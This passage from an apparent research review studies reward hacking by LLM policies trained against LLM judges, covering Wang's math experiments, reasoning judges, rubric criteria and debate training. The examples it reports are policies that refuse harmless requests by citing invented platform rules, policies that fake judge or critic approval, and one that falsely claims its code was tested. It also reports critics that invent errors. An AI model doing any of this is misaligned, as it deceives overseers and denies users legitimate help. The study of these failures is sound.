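| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
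| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 61% → 47% | not logged | 55% → 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |

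Every judge started with a J between 0.24 and 0.64, so every policy should have improved if the judges' errors had been random. No policy gained more than 4 points at any check, averaged over its runs. Four points is about one standard error for 200 problems, so small gains remain possible. Accuracy ended where it began with the 7B judge and fell with the others.

The false-positive rate might have risen partly because training changed which problems the policies failed. Wang checked this on 324 problems that both policies had failed in every sample before training, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by similar amounts on those problems.

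By the end of training, even the 7B judge accepted about half of wrong answers. In one accepted solution, the 1.5B policy correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 54% in the table is too high because the program that checked answers against the key sometimes misread correct answers as wrong. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 50%.

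Wang also trained both policies on the answer key with the same settings. After 150 steps, the 1.5B policy had gained 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under a judge was due to the judges' labels. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). It did not clearly improve even with perfect labels, so the judges' labels may have had little to do with its lack of progress. Each policy had only two runs, and longer training might have helped the smaller one.

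### Sharpening without new ability

Accuracy on the training problems was more encouraging, rising at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. But during training the policy samples each token at random according to its probabilities, while the accuracies in the table come from *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token. Sharpening raises accuracy with sampling but barely changes it with greedy decoding.

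Wang used this difference to test for sharpening, comparing policies after 50 steps with the starting policies on the held-out problems. Trained against the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy gained 12.9 points with sampling and 0.4 with greedy decoding. The 1.5B policy gained 23.2 and 3.5 points. Wang checked four pairings in which training accuracy had risen, and the rise in each was mostly sharpening. Policies trained on the answer key showed the same pattern at step 50, so early sharpening is not a sign of bad labels.

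The test does not rule out some real learning. The intervals include gains under greedy decoding of up to 6 and 9 points in the two pairings with the 3B judge. On problems that the 1.5B policy got wrong with greedy decoding, the share of correct samples also rose, from 11.6% to 21.6%.

These results also weaken Agnihotri and Kapoor's evidence of new ability, which is a 3.2-point rise in the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. That share rose by about 10 points in one of Wang's two pairings with the 3B judge and about 20 in the other, yet greedy accuracy did not detectably change in either.

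### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this *gap account*, the judge's lead over the policy determines how fast and how far hacking goes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) similarly models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. On the rival *judge account*, hacking depends on the judge's own quality and only a little on the policy's ability. If the gap account is right, a judge that is safe today will become unsafe as policies improve, even if its verdicts on today's answers are excellent.

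Kenton and colleagues found that hacking came faster when they weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fifty words. Both accounts predict this, because weakening the judge lowers both its quality and its lead. Telling the accounts apart requires pairings in which the judge with the larger lead is the worse judge.

Wang chose two such comparisons in advance. In the table, *lead* is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. *Depth* is the rise in the false-positive rate from its pre-training value, FPR₀, as a fraction of the largest possible rise, (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀). The last column is the average depth over steps 101–150.

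| Comparison | Policy and judge | Lead | Steps until depth reaches 0.5 | Later depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The gap account predicts slower and shallower hacking in the first row of each comparison, but the opposite happened both times. In the first comparison, the judge with the larger lead reached the threshold 3.5 times sooner.

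Four of the judges were used to train both policies, which allows another check of the gap account. The judge has a smaller lead over the larger policy, so the account predicts deeper hacking. Hacking was instead shallower for the larger policy with the 3B Qwen judge and about equally deep with the other three, once the misread answers are corrected. Gao and colleagues had also found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount.

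Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Between lead and depth, it was −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34). This seems to favor the judge account, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. For the speed of hacking, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the accounts. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat pairings that share a judge or a policy as independent.

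All four judges used to train both policies also had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers than on the smaller one's. A stronger policy can therefore lower a judge's AUC, which is the judge account's measure of how good a judge is.

The more serious limitation is that Wang barely tested what worries Kenton and colleagues, a policy becoming more capable than its judge. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%). Hacking began no sooner with this judge than with the 1.5B Qwen judge, but the two come from different model generations, and both ended up accepting almost everything. The evidence favors the judge account as long as the judge is at least as capable as the policy, but it doesn't settle what happens once the policy overtakes the judge.

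### More accurate judges that fail sooner

The correlation with AUC comes from general-purpose models not trained to grade, so it may not hold for judges that became more accurate through training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to decide whether an answer matches a reference. They used it only on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, where fine-tuning raised its average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

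When a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with this judge, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's grades of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to write text that the judge accepted even though it had no mathematical content. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six math benchmarks. A policy trained with the original judge, before fine-tuning, averaged 57.3%, and one trained with the rules alone averaged 55.0%.

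A third judge, xVerify-3B, was more accurate than either and showed no hacking. It gives its verdict without written reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. If so, extra computation could make a judge easier to hack even as it makes the labels more accurate. But xVerify-3B also differs from the other judges in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

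*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the same fine-tuned judge and its base model with another policy. On hard problems, the policy hacked the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in one, although the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). The paper's explanation is that training can reward a flaw only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. A flaw that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per 256 answers. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 1.2, so the first should spread sooner even though the judge accepts it less often.

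A flaw took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first flaw to take hold was always the one with the highest product of its frequency and the rate at which the judge accepted it. In only 6 of the 12 runs was it also the flaw the judge accepted most often. In some runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. A short run may therefore reveal a different weakness from the one that dominates a long run.

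Hacking occurred only on hard problems. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 60% to 70% of answers to easy ones. Because GRPO gives rarer rewards more weight, each accepted flaw counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems. Avoiding hard problems would prevent hacking, but it would also remove the problems from which a policy has the most to learn.

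On this account, hacking depends on the overlap between what a policy writes and what its judge wrongly accepts. That could explain why neither the judge's accuracy nor its lead over the policy reliably predicts hacking. The evidence comes from one small policy, and the flaws were too rare in its natural answers to spread within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning, so the experiments are better evidence of which known flaw spreads first than of how often hacking would arise on its own.

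### What a better fixed judge buys

When Wang's 0.5B policy was trained against the 1.5B Qwen judge, depth reached 0.3 at about step 14, compared with step 49 for the 7B judge. Accuracy at step 150 was 9% with the 1.5B judge and 33% with the 7B one, but even 33% was no higher than before training. A developer without an answer key would have seen acceptance reach 100% with the 1.5B judge and only 58% with the 7B one, and might have kept the less accurate policy.

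Training against a fixed judge can improve a policy as well as prevent losses. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policies improved over 100 steps, and accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' runs rose before hacking began. In such cases, a better judge lets the developer train for longer before training stops helping.

Wang's judges differed in size and training, and all of them answered in a single token, so comparing them does not test the effect of extra computation at grading time. Kenton and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because their weakened judge had the same weights but less room to reason. Hacking came faster with that judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) goes further, reporting that policies trained against judges that reason at length kept improving when scored by a gold-standard judge, while those trained against non-reasoning judges did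 not.

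## Training with judges that reason at length

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* is the most direct test of whether a judge's reasoning helps the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the same policies against judges that reason before scoring and judges that do not.

The prompts are ordinary chatbot requests, such as writing an essay, so they have no answer key. Liu and colleagues therefore followed Gao and colleagues' design and used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge. The judge runs at its highest reasoning effort and gives each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9.

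The judges used in training are Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 164,000 answers that gpt-oss-120b had scored. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score immediately. The reasoning judges have at most 8 billion parameters because they take more compute to run. They first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores (*distillation*), then trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 − (error in the score)²/81. GRPO mainly taught them to finish their output in the right format.

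In each run, Liu and colleagues froze one judge and trained a policy against it with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B and used prompts that had not appeared in the judges' training. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 other prompts. A full run took about 120 hours, and hosting a reasoning judge required as many GPUs as training the policy.

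### Similar judges, different policies

To measure how closely a judge matches gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

They report it multiplied by 100, so a perfect match is 100 and chance agreement is 0. They computed it on 738 answers written by other models.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B had an agreement of 41.73 before fine-tuning and 87.82 after. The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.94. A developer choosing by agreement would therefore have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge, which also doesn't have to write out its reasoning for every answer.

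When policies were trained with non-reasoning judges of any size, the training judge's score rose to the maximum of 9 for most policies, while the score from gpt-oss-120b ended in a steep decline. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, as Gao and colleagues had found. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Only the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, led to a decline, and it was milder than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

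By the gold-standard score, then, reasoning judges solved the problem of hacking. The answers themselves show otherwise.

### What the high-scoring answers contained

Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama policy they had trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refuses a harmless request, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and claims that it violates a platform rule, which the policy makes up to fit the request. It then adds text suggesting that the answer has ended, followed by what looks like an independent assessment praising the refusal.

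One of gpt-oss-120b's judgments, which the paper prints in full, shows why this works. The judge treats the made-up rule as real almost from its first sentence. It then reasons sensibly that a polite refusal with an offer of other help is the right response, and gives the response a 9. Longer reasoning would help only if the judge went back and checked where the rule came from.

After seeing manipulative answers in preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to look for answers crafted to get a high score and to rate them as very poor. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still did not detect it.

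The late, steep rise in the gold-standard score fits this explanation, since the score may have risen slowly until some answers contained enough of the trick to stand out from their group.

Reasoning judges may still be better at resisting simple tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which the "answer" was just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted these answers 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6%, and o1, a reasoning model, 6.0%. These models differ in much more than whether they reason. But if reasoning does block simple tricks, a policy has to find a more elaborate one to fool the judge, as this policy did.

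The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The scores below are approximately win rates, adjusted for length and formatting. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts, which are mostly about programming and math.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
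|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that scores answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy that refuses requests scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and far above a Llama model almost nine times its size. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

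The policy in the second row comes from a separate experiment with *pairwise* judges, which pick the better of two answers. Each answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with a judge that scores answers individually. After fine-tuning, the pairwise judge matched gpt-oss-120b's choice 94.8% of the time with reasoning and 90.0% without. Again, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked it, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well according to gpt-oss-120b.

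This second policy does attempt the task, but it also adds requirements that the user never stated and that its own answer meets. GPT-4.1 tends to treat them as the user's and marks the other answer down for ignoring them. In one example, the user asked for a program that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. GPT-4.1 rated the policy's answer significantly better than o3-mini's. The policy claimed to have tested its program, but the program would probably have failed when run, because it calls a screenshot function that MoviePy, the video library it uses, does not appear to have.

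### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judges. The table lists the judges that score individual answers, in order of their agreement with gpt-oss-120b. The last column describes gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies trained with each judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | hacking |
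| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.34 | keeps rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.94 | keeps rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | severe hacking |

The two judges whose policies kept improving rank second and sixth out of eight in agreement on a fixed set of answers, so this measure is a poor predictor of the outcome here.

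The comparison of effort levels comes closest to varying only the judge's computation. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium one 200 and the high one 982. Higher effort led to higher agreement and to policies that scored better with gpt-oss-120b. However, each judge was fine-tuned separately, on reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote at that effort level, and the low-effort judge had only 125,000 training examples, while the others had about 165,000 each. The comparison therefore does not show the effect of giving a single judge more time to reason.

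Reasoning did not prevent hacking without distillation. When Liu and colleagues trained the judges with reinforcement learning alone, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement fell by less than a point, but policies hacked it much as they had hacked the non-reasoning judges. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B that reasons also worked poorly as a judge. Its scores for the policies rose quickly, while gpt-oss-120b's rose only a little.

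Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to learn from the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. But shared blind spots could also explain their results. As with RISE and GPT-4o, a judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b has probably learned some of its blind spots too, so the gold-standard score can't reveal a policy that exploits them. A judge trained without that reasoning may have different blind spots, and gpt-oss-120b's score would then reveal the exploitation. If so, policies hacked both kinds of judge, and the reasoning judges only made the hacking harder to detect. One could test this by distilling the reasoning judge from a different strong model and checking whether gpt-oss-120b's score still keeps rising.

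The rubrics in the first row are lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt. They raised Qwen3-14B's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 before fine-tuning and from 87.82 to 89.72 after it. The 89.72 is the highest agreement in the table, but the rubrics did not prevent hacking.

Penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy did not prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the policy's scores from gpt-oss-120b showed similar hacking each time. They did not test the penalty with a reasoning judge. It might have at least delayed the Llama policy from learning to refuse every request, since that is a large change from how the policy starts out.

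### A study with the opposite result

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also compared reasoning and non-reasoning Qwen3 judges and found that the non-reasoning ones usually trained better policies. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | general chatbot requests | creative writing |
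| Gold-standard judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which does not |
| Training of the reasoning judges | distillation, then reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning only |
| Training of the policies | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Judges that produced the higher-scoring policies | reasoning | non-reasoning, in 7 of 8 settings |

Online DPO works like ordinary DPO, except that the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers during training for the judge to compare. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold-standard judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This judge picked the higher-voted story in 79% of pairs it had not seen.

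The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size when tested on pairs of human-written stories, but the policies trained with them usually peaked lower. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the gold-standard judge would prefer the other policy about two-thirds of the time. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in five of the eight settings, though these intervals don't include variation between training runs. The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and the end of training, 130 points compared with 60.

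Even among checkpoints of the same reasoning judge, a more accurate one did not always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved their 4-billion-parameter judge at several points during training. The checkpoint from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the one from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges without distillation, and when Liu and colleagues did the same, policies hacked the resulting judges. Raychev and colleagues also ended their runs before the point at which the gold-standard score rose steeply in Liu and colleagues' study. Each study's best judges matched its gold-standard judge in whether they reasoned, which they did in one study but not in the other. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that such a similarity could explain some of their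 result. If so, both studies may have mainly measured how well a judge imitates the gold-standard judge.

A different model, Qwen3-235B, compared the best answers from two of the settings and chose those from the policies trained with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. No humans compared the stories. The high scores also seem to have come partly from a formula. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge began with the same line.

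### Checks that a persuasive answer cannot pass

Several other studies support using judges that reason, or judges whose reasoning someone has checked, but only some of their evaluations would have detected the behavior that Liu and colleagues found.

*R-Align* (2026) tests policies on tasks with answer keys as well as on general requests. It compares two reasoning judges, one trained only on whether its final verdict is right and one whose training also checks the reasons it gives. A policy based on Qwen3-8B scored 47.4 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench when trained with the first judge and 75.4 when trained with the second. This gap is large, and a policy cannot raise its score on the benchmark by writing more persuasively. On the math competition AIME 2025, the scores were 58.3 and 64.2, a difference of only about two of the 30 problems. According to *R-Align*, the policy trained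 with the verdict-only judge had lost ability it previously had. Judges of this kind, which reason but are trained only on verdicts, also did badly in the other two studies.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar comparison and reports a 7-point gain in creative writing from also supervising the judge's reasons. It measures this gain on Arena-Hard-V2, where a policy that refuses requests scored 89.6%, so the gain alone does not show that the writing improved.

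*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains a policy with a reward model that reasons before it outputs a score. A third model, Qwen3.7-plus, preferred that policy's answers to those of the untrained policy 56.9% of the time, and to those of a policy trained with a conventional reward model 58.5% of the time. The paper concludes from this difference that training with the conventional reward model made the policy worse than no training, but 1.6 points from a language model judge is weak evidence for that.

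Using several strong judges reduces the risk that one model's blind spot decides the result, but the result can still depend on what the judges are asked. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions. The training judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and gpt-oss-120b, the model Liu and colleagues used as their gold standard, in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers against the same criteria. Each panel member had a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 against human experts, within the range of agreement other studies report between human graders.

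On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. The better training judge clearly helped on this measure. The share grew from 39% to 65% over training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with physician-written criteria, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

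Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three models which answers were better overall, without showing them the criteria. The panel had preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8% of the medical prompts when it saw the criteria, but it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy learned to write longer answers that covered more of the criteria but contained more false claims.

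This failure differs from the one with the made-up rules. gpt-oss-120b applied the criteria fairly well, but the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good. A more accurate judge would not have fixed that, although the loss in overall quality with gpt-oss-120b was less than half as large as with GPT-4o-mini.

The Llama policy that refuses everything is clearly worse than the chatbot it started from, since it will not write even an essay on good habits. It is less clear whether the reasoning judges had improved their policies before the steep rise, when the gold-standard score was growing slowly. If those early gains were real, a developer could benefit from a reasoning judge by stopping training early, but would need a way to tell when to stop that does not rely on a similar judge.

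Some checks of this kind are easy to run. The developer could count how often the policy refuses harmless requests, or include test problems with an answer key that the judge never sees, as Zhou did. In Wang's grade-school math experiments, the judges answered in a single token. Repeating those experiments with judges that reason at length would show directly whether the policies' accuracy rises. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead plants known biases in the judge, so that researchers know which behavior to look for.

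Essays and stories have no answer key, so the most direct check is to have people compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends such held-out human judgments for any policy trained against a learned reward. If people prefer one checkpoint 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would be enough to detect the preference in four out of five experiments. Those comparisons would cost little compared with a training run that occupies 64 GPUs for five days.

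## Training a critic alongside the policy

Adding a critic to a frozen judge still leaves the policy training against a fixed target if the critic never learns. The policy can then learn which wrong answers get past both. *Debate training* lets the critic learn as well.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the idea as a training game. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, a human decides which gave the most true and useful information, and the agents learn by playing against each other. Some later work, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), measured whether the judge reached better verdicts. Kenton and colleagues asked whether the policy itself gives better answers after training with a critic.

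### How the training works

In their version, one policy plays both roles, with a different prompt for each:

1. As the *generator*, the policy reasons privately about a math problem, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. As the *critic*, it reads the problem and the written solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. A frozen judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and r is the share of verdicts in the generator's favor.
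4. The generator receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r.

If six of the eight verdicts favor the generator, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic also loses reward if it exceeds a word limit.

For each problem, the algorithm randomly picks one turn to train, either the solution or the critique. If it picks the critique, the policy writes one solution and then several critiques of it. If it picks the solution, the policy writes several solutions and one critique of each. The algorithm updates the weights only on the chosen turn, so about half of each batch trains the policy to write solutions.

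At deployment, the developer keeps only the generator's first answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie during training, as long as its attacks lead the generator to give better answers.

### Why it matters that the critic adapts

Suppose again that a judge accepts 90% of right answers but 95% of answers with one particular error. If a fixed critic never mentions the error, the error can spread as before. A critic trained alongside the generator might learn to explain the error, cutting the judge's acceptance of those answers to 20%. If 1% of answers contain the error, learning to explain it raises the critic's average reward by 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075. If 40% contain it, the gain is 0.30. The critic's incentive to expose an error therefore grows as the error spreads, and once the critic exposes it reliably, the generator earns more reward for right answers than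 for answers with the error.

This works only if the critic detects the error and the judge accepts the critique. Neither is certain, since the critic has the same weights as the generator and may miss the same errors.

### Accuracy at the peak and afterward

Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary set of competition-style math problems, half for training and half for validation. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. In the baseline, the generator trained on the judge's votes without a critic. Another run used the answer key.

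| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a learning critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Before rounding, debate gained 2.11 of the 4.67 points that separate the baseline from the answer key, or 45%. That percentage is imprecise because the answer key has only one run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would be 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

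The difference after accuracy peaks matters more in practice than the difference at the peak, because stopping the judge-only baseline at its peak requires an answer key. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With the critic, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, and MCC remained stable for much longer.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so the generator had less opportunity to exploit the judge by any given step. A baseline trained at the lower rate would show how much this matters. Kenton and colleagues did check that the debate models were learning. They paired generators with critics from slightly earlier or later in training and found that the critic improved for roughly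 the first 25% of the steps and the generator for about 40%, with no clear cycling afterward.

### What the policies wrote

Without a critic, the policy learned to add comments approving its own solution, written as if they came from the judge or from the critic its prompt had told it to expect. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge checked less even though its weights were frozen, so a developer who chooses a judge that reasons at length may find that it hardly reasons at all about the answers the policy has learned to write.

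One late baseline solution is to a problem about a secretary's pile of letters. During the day, a boss adds nine letters to the top of the pile in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy counted the possible subsets of letters 1 to 7 still in the pile, with letter 9 always typed first after lunch, and got 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon. Including these cases gives the correct answer, 704. The policy surrounded its answer with invented remarks by a judge and a critic who found no errors, and the real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

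In a debate run, the critic exposed a subtler mistake in fewer than 100 words. For positive x, y and z, let E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z. The problem was to find the smallest possible value of EF, given that E + F = 8. The generator derived a lower limit of about 3.62 for E, assumed that E could reach it, and answered 15.86. The critic objected that no positive x, y and z give that value of E. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The correct minimum is about 15.97, so a rough check of the number would probably have missed the error.

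Hacking also transferred easily to new problems. Validation reward stayed much closer to training reward with an LLM judge than with the answer key, and the difference grew when Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data. They suggest that the same persuasive tricks work on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. Impersonating the judge, for example, requires no understanding of the problem.

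Two simpler remedies without a critic failed. When the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, the policy hacked it faster than it hacked the baseline judge, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write short, numbered steps led to a lower peak and a steeper decline, perhaps because the format interfered with its reasoning.

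### When a rebuttal helps

Kenton and colleagues also tried a third turn, in which the generator answers the critique before the judge votes. This gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge, but it did help with their weakened judge, which answers briefly and without reasoning. The weakened judge's MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. Validation accuracy followed the same order.

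With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a policy nearly as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge with a critique. The weakened judge's MCC was lower throughout but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more for keeping accuracy high than its initial accuracy. Low judge accuracy still slows training.

In the grading experiments of Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, the speeches after the critic's opening statement changed almost no verdicts. A likely reason is that their critics had no training in winning debates and could agree with a right answer. A critic that trains against a weak judge learns which false objections persuade it. Kenton and colleagues' critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and easily swayed the weakened judge.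 A rebuttal gives such a judge a reason to doubt the critic, but it helps less when the judge can spot false objections unaided.

If this explanation is right, rebuttals should mainly keep correct answers from being rejected, which would raise the true-positive rate. MCC cannot show this because it combines false positives and false negatives. Slower training may also have contributed, since with three turns only a third of the training goes to the generator's first answer.

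The generator's rebuttals fell short of honest argument, using bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues still find the result tentatively encouraging, because the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and the generator's first answers improved.

### Instructions to mislead

To test whether the reward could overcome a deceptive prompt, Kenton and colleagues told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt, but training brought it to a similar peak, both with and without a critic. At first the generator sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Correct solutions apparently convinced the judge more easily than deceptive ones.

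With the weakened judge, the critic was also told to cause wrong verdicts by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones. The reward discourages only the first of these, since defending a wrong answer loses the critic votes, while a successful attack on a right answer earns them. The trained critic kept inventing errors, and the judge became less accurate, but the generator still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

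Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a policy can drop an instruction as soon as following it lowers the reward. A policy that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct, and they leave that case to future work.

### Critics that fool the judge

A critic receives the same reward for getting a right answer rejected as for exposing a wrong one, and as the generator improves, there are fewer wrong answers to expose. Suppose 80% of the generator's answers are right, and false criticism lowers the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 60%. False criticism then adds an average of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the critic's reward per critique. If the judge would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers, exposing all of them would add only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

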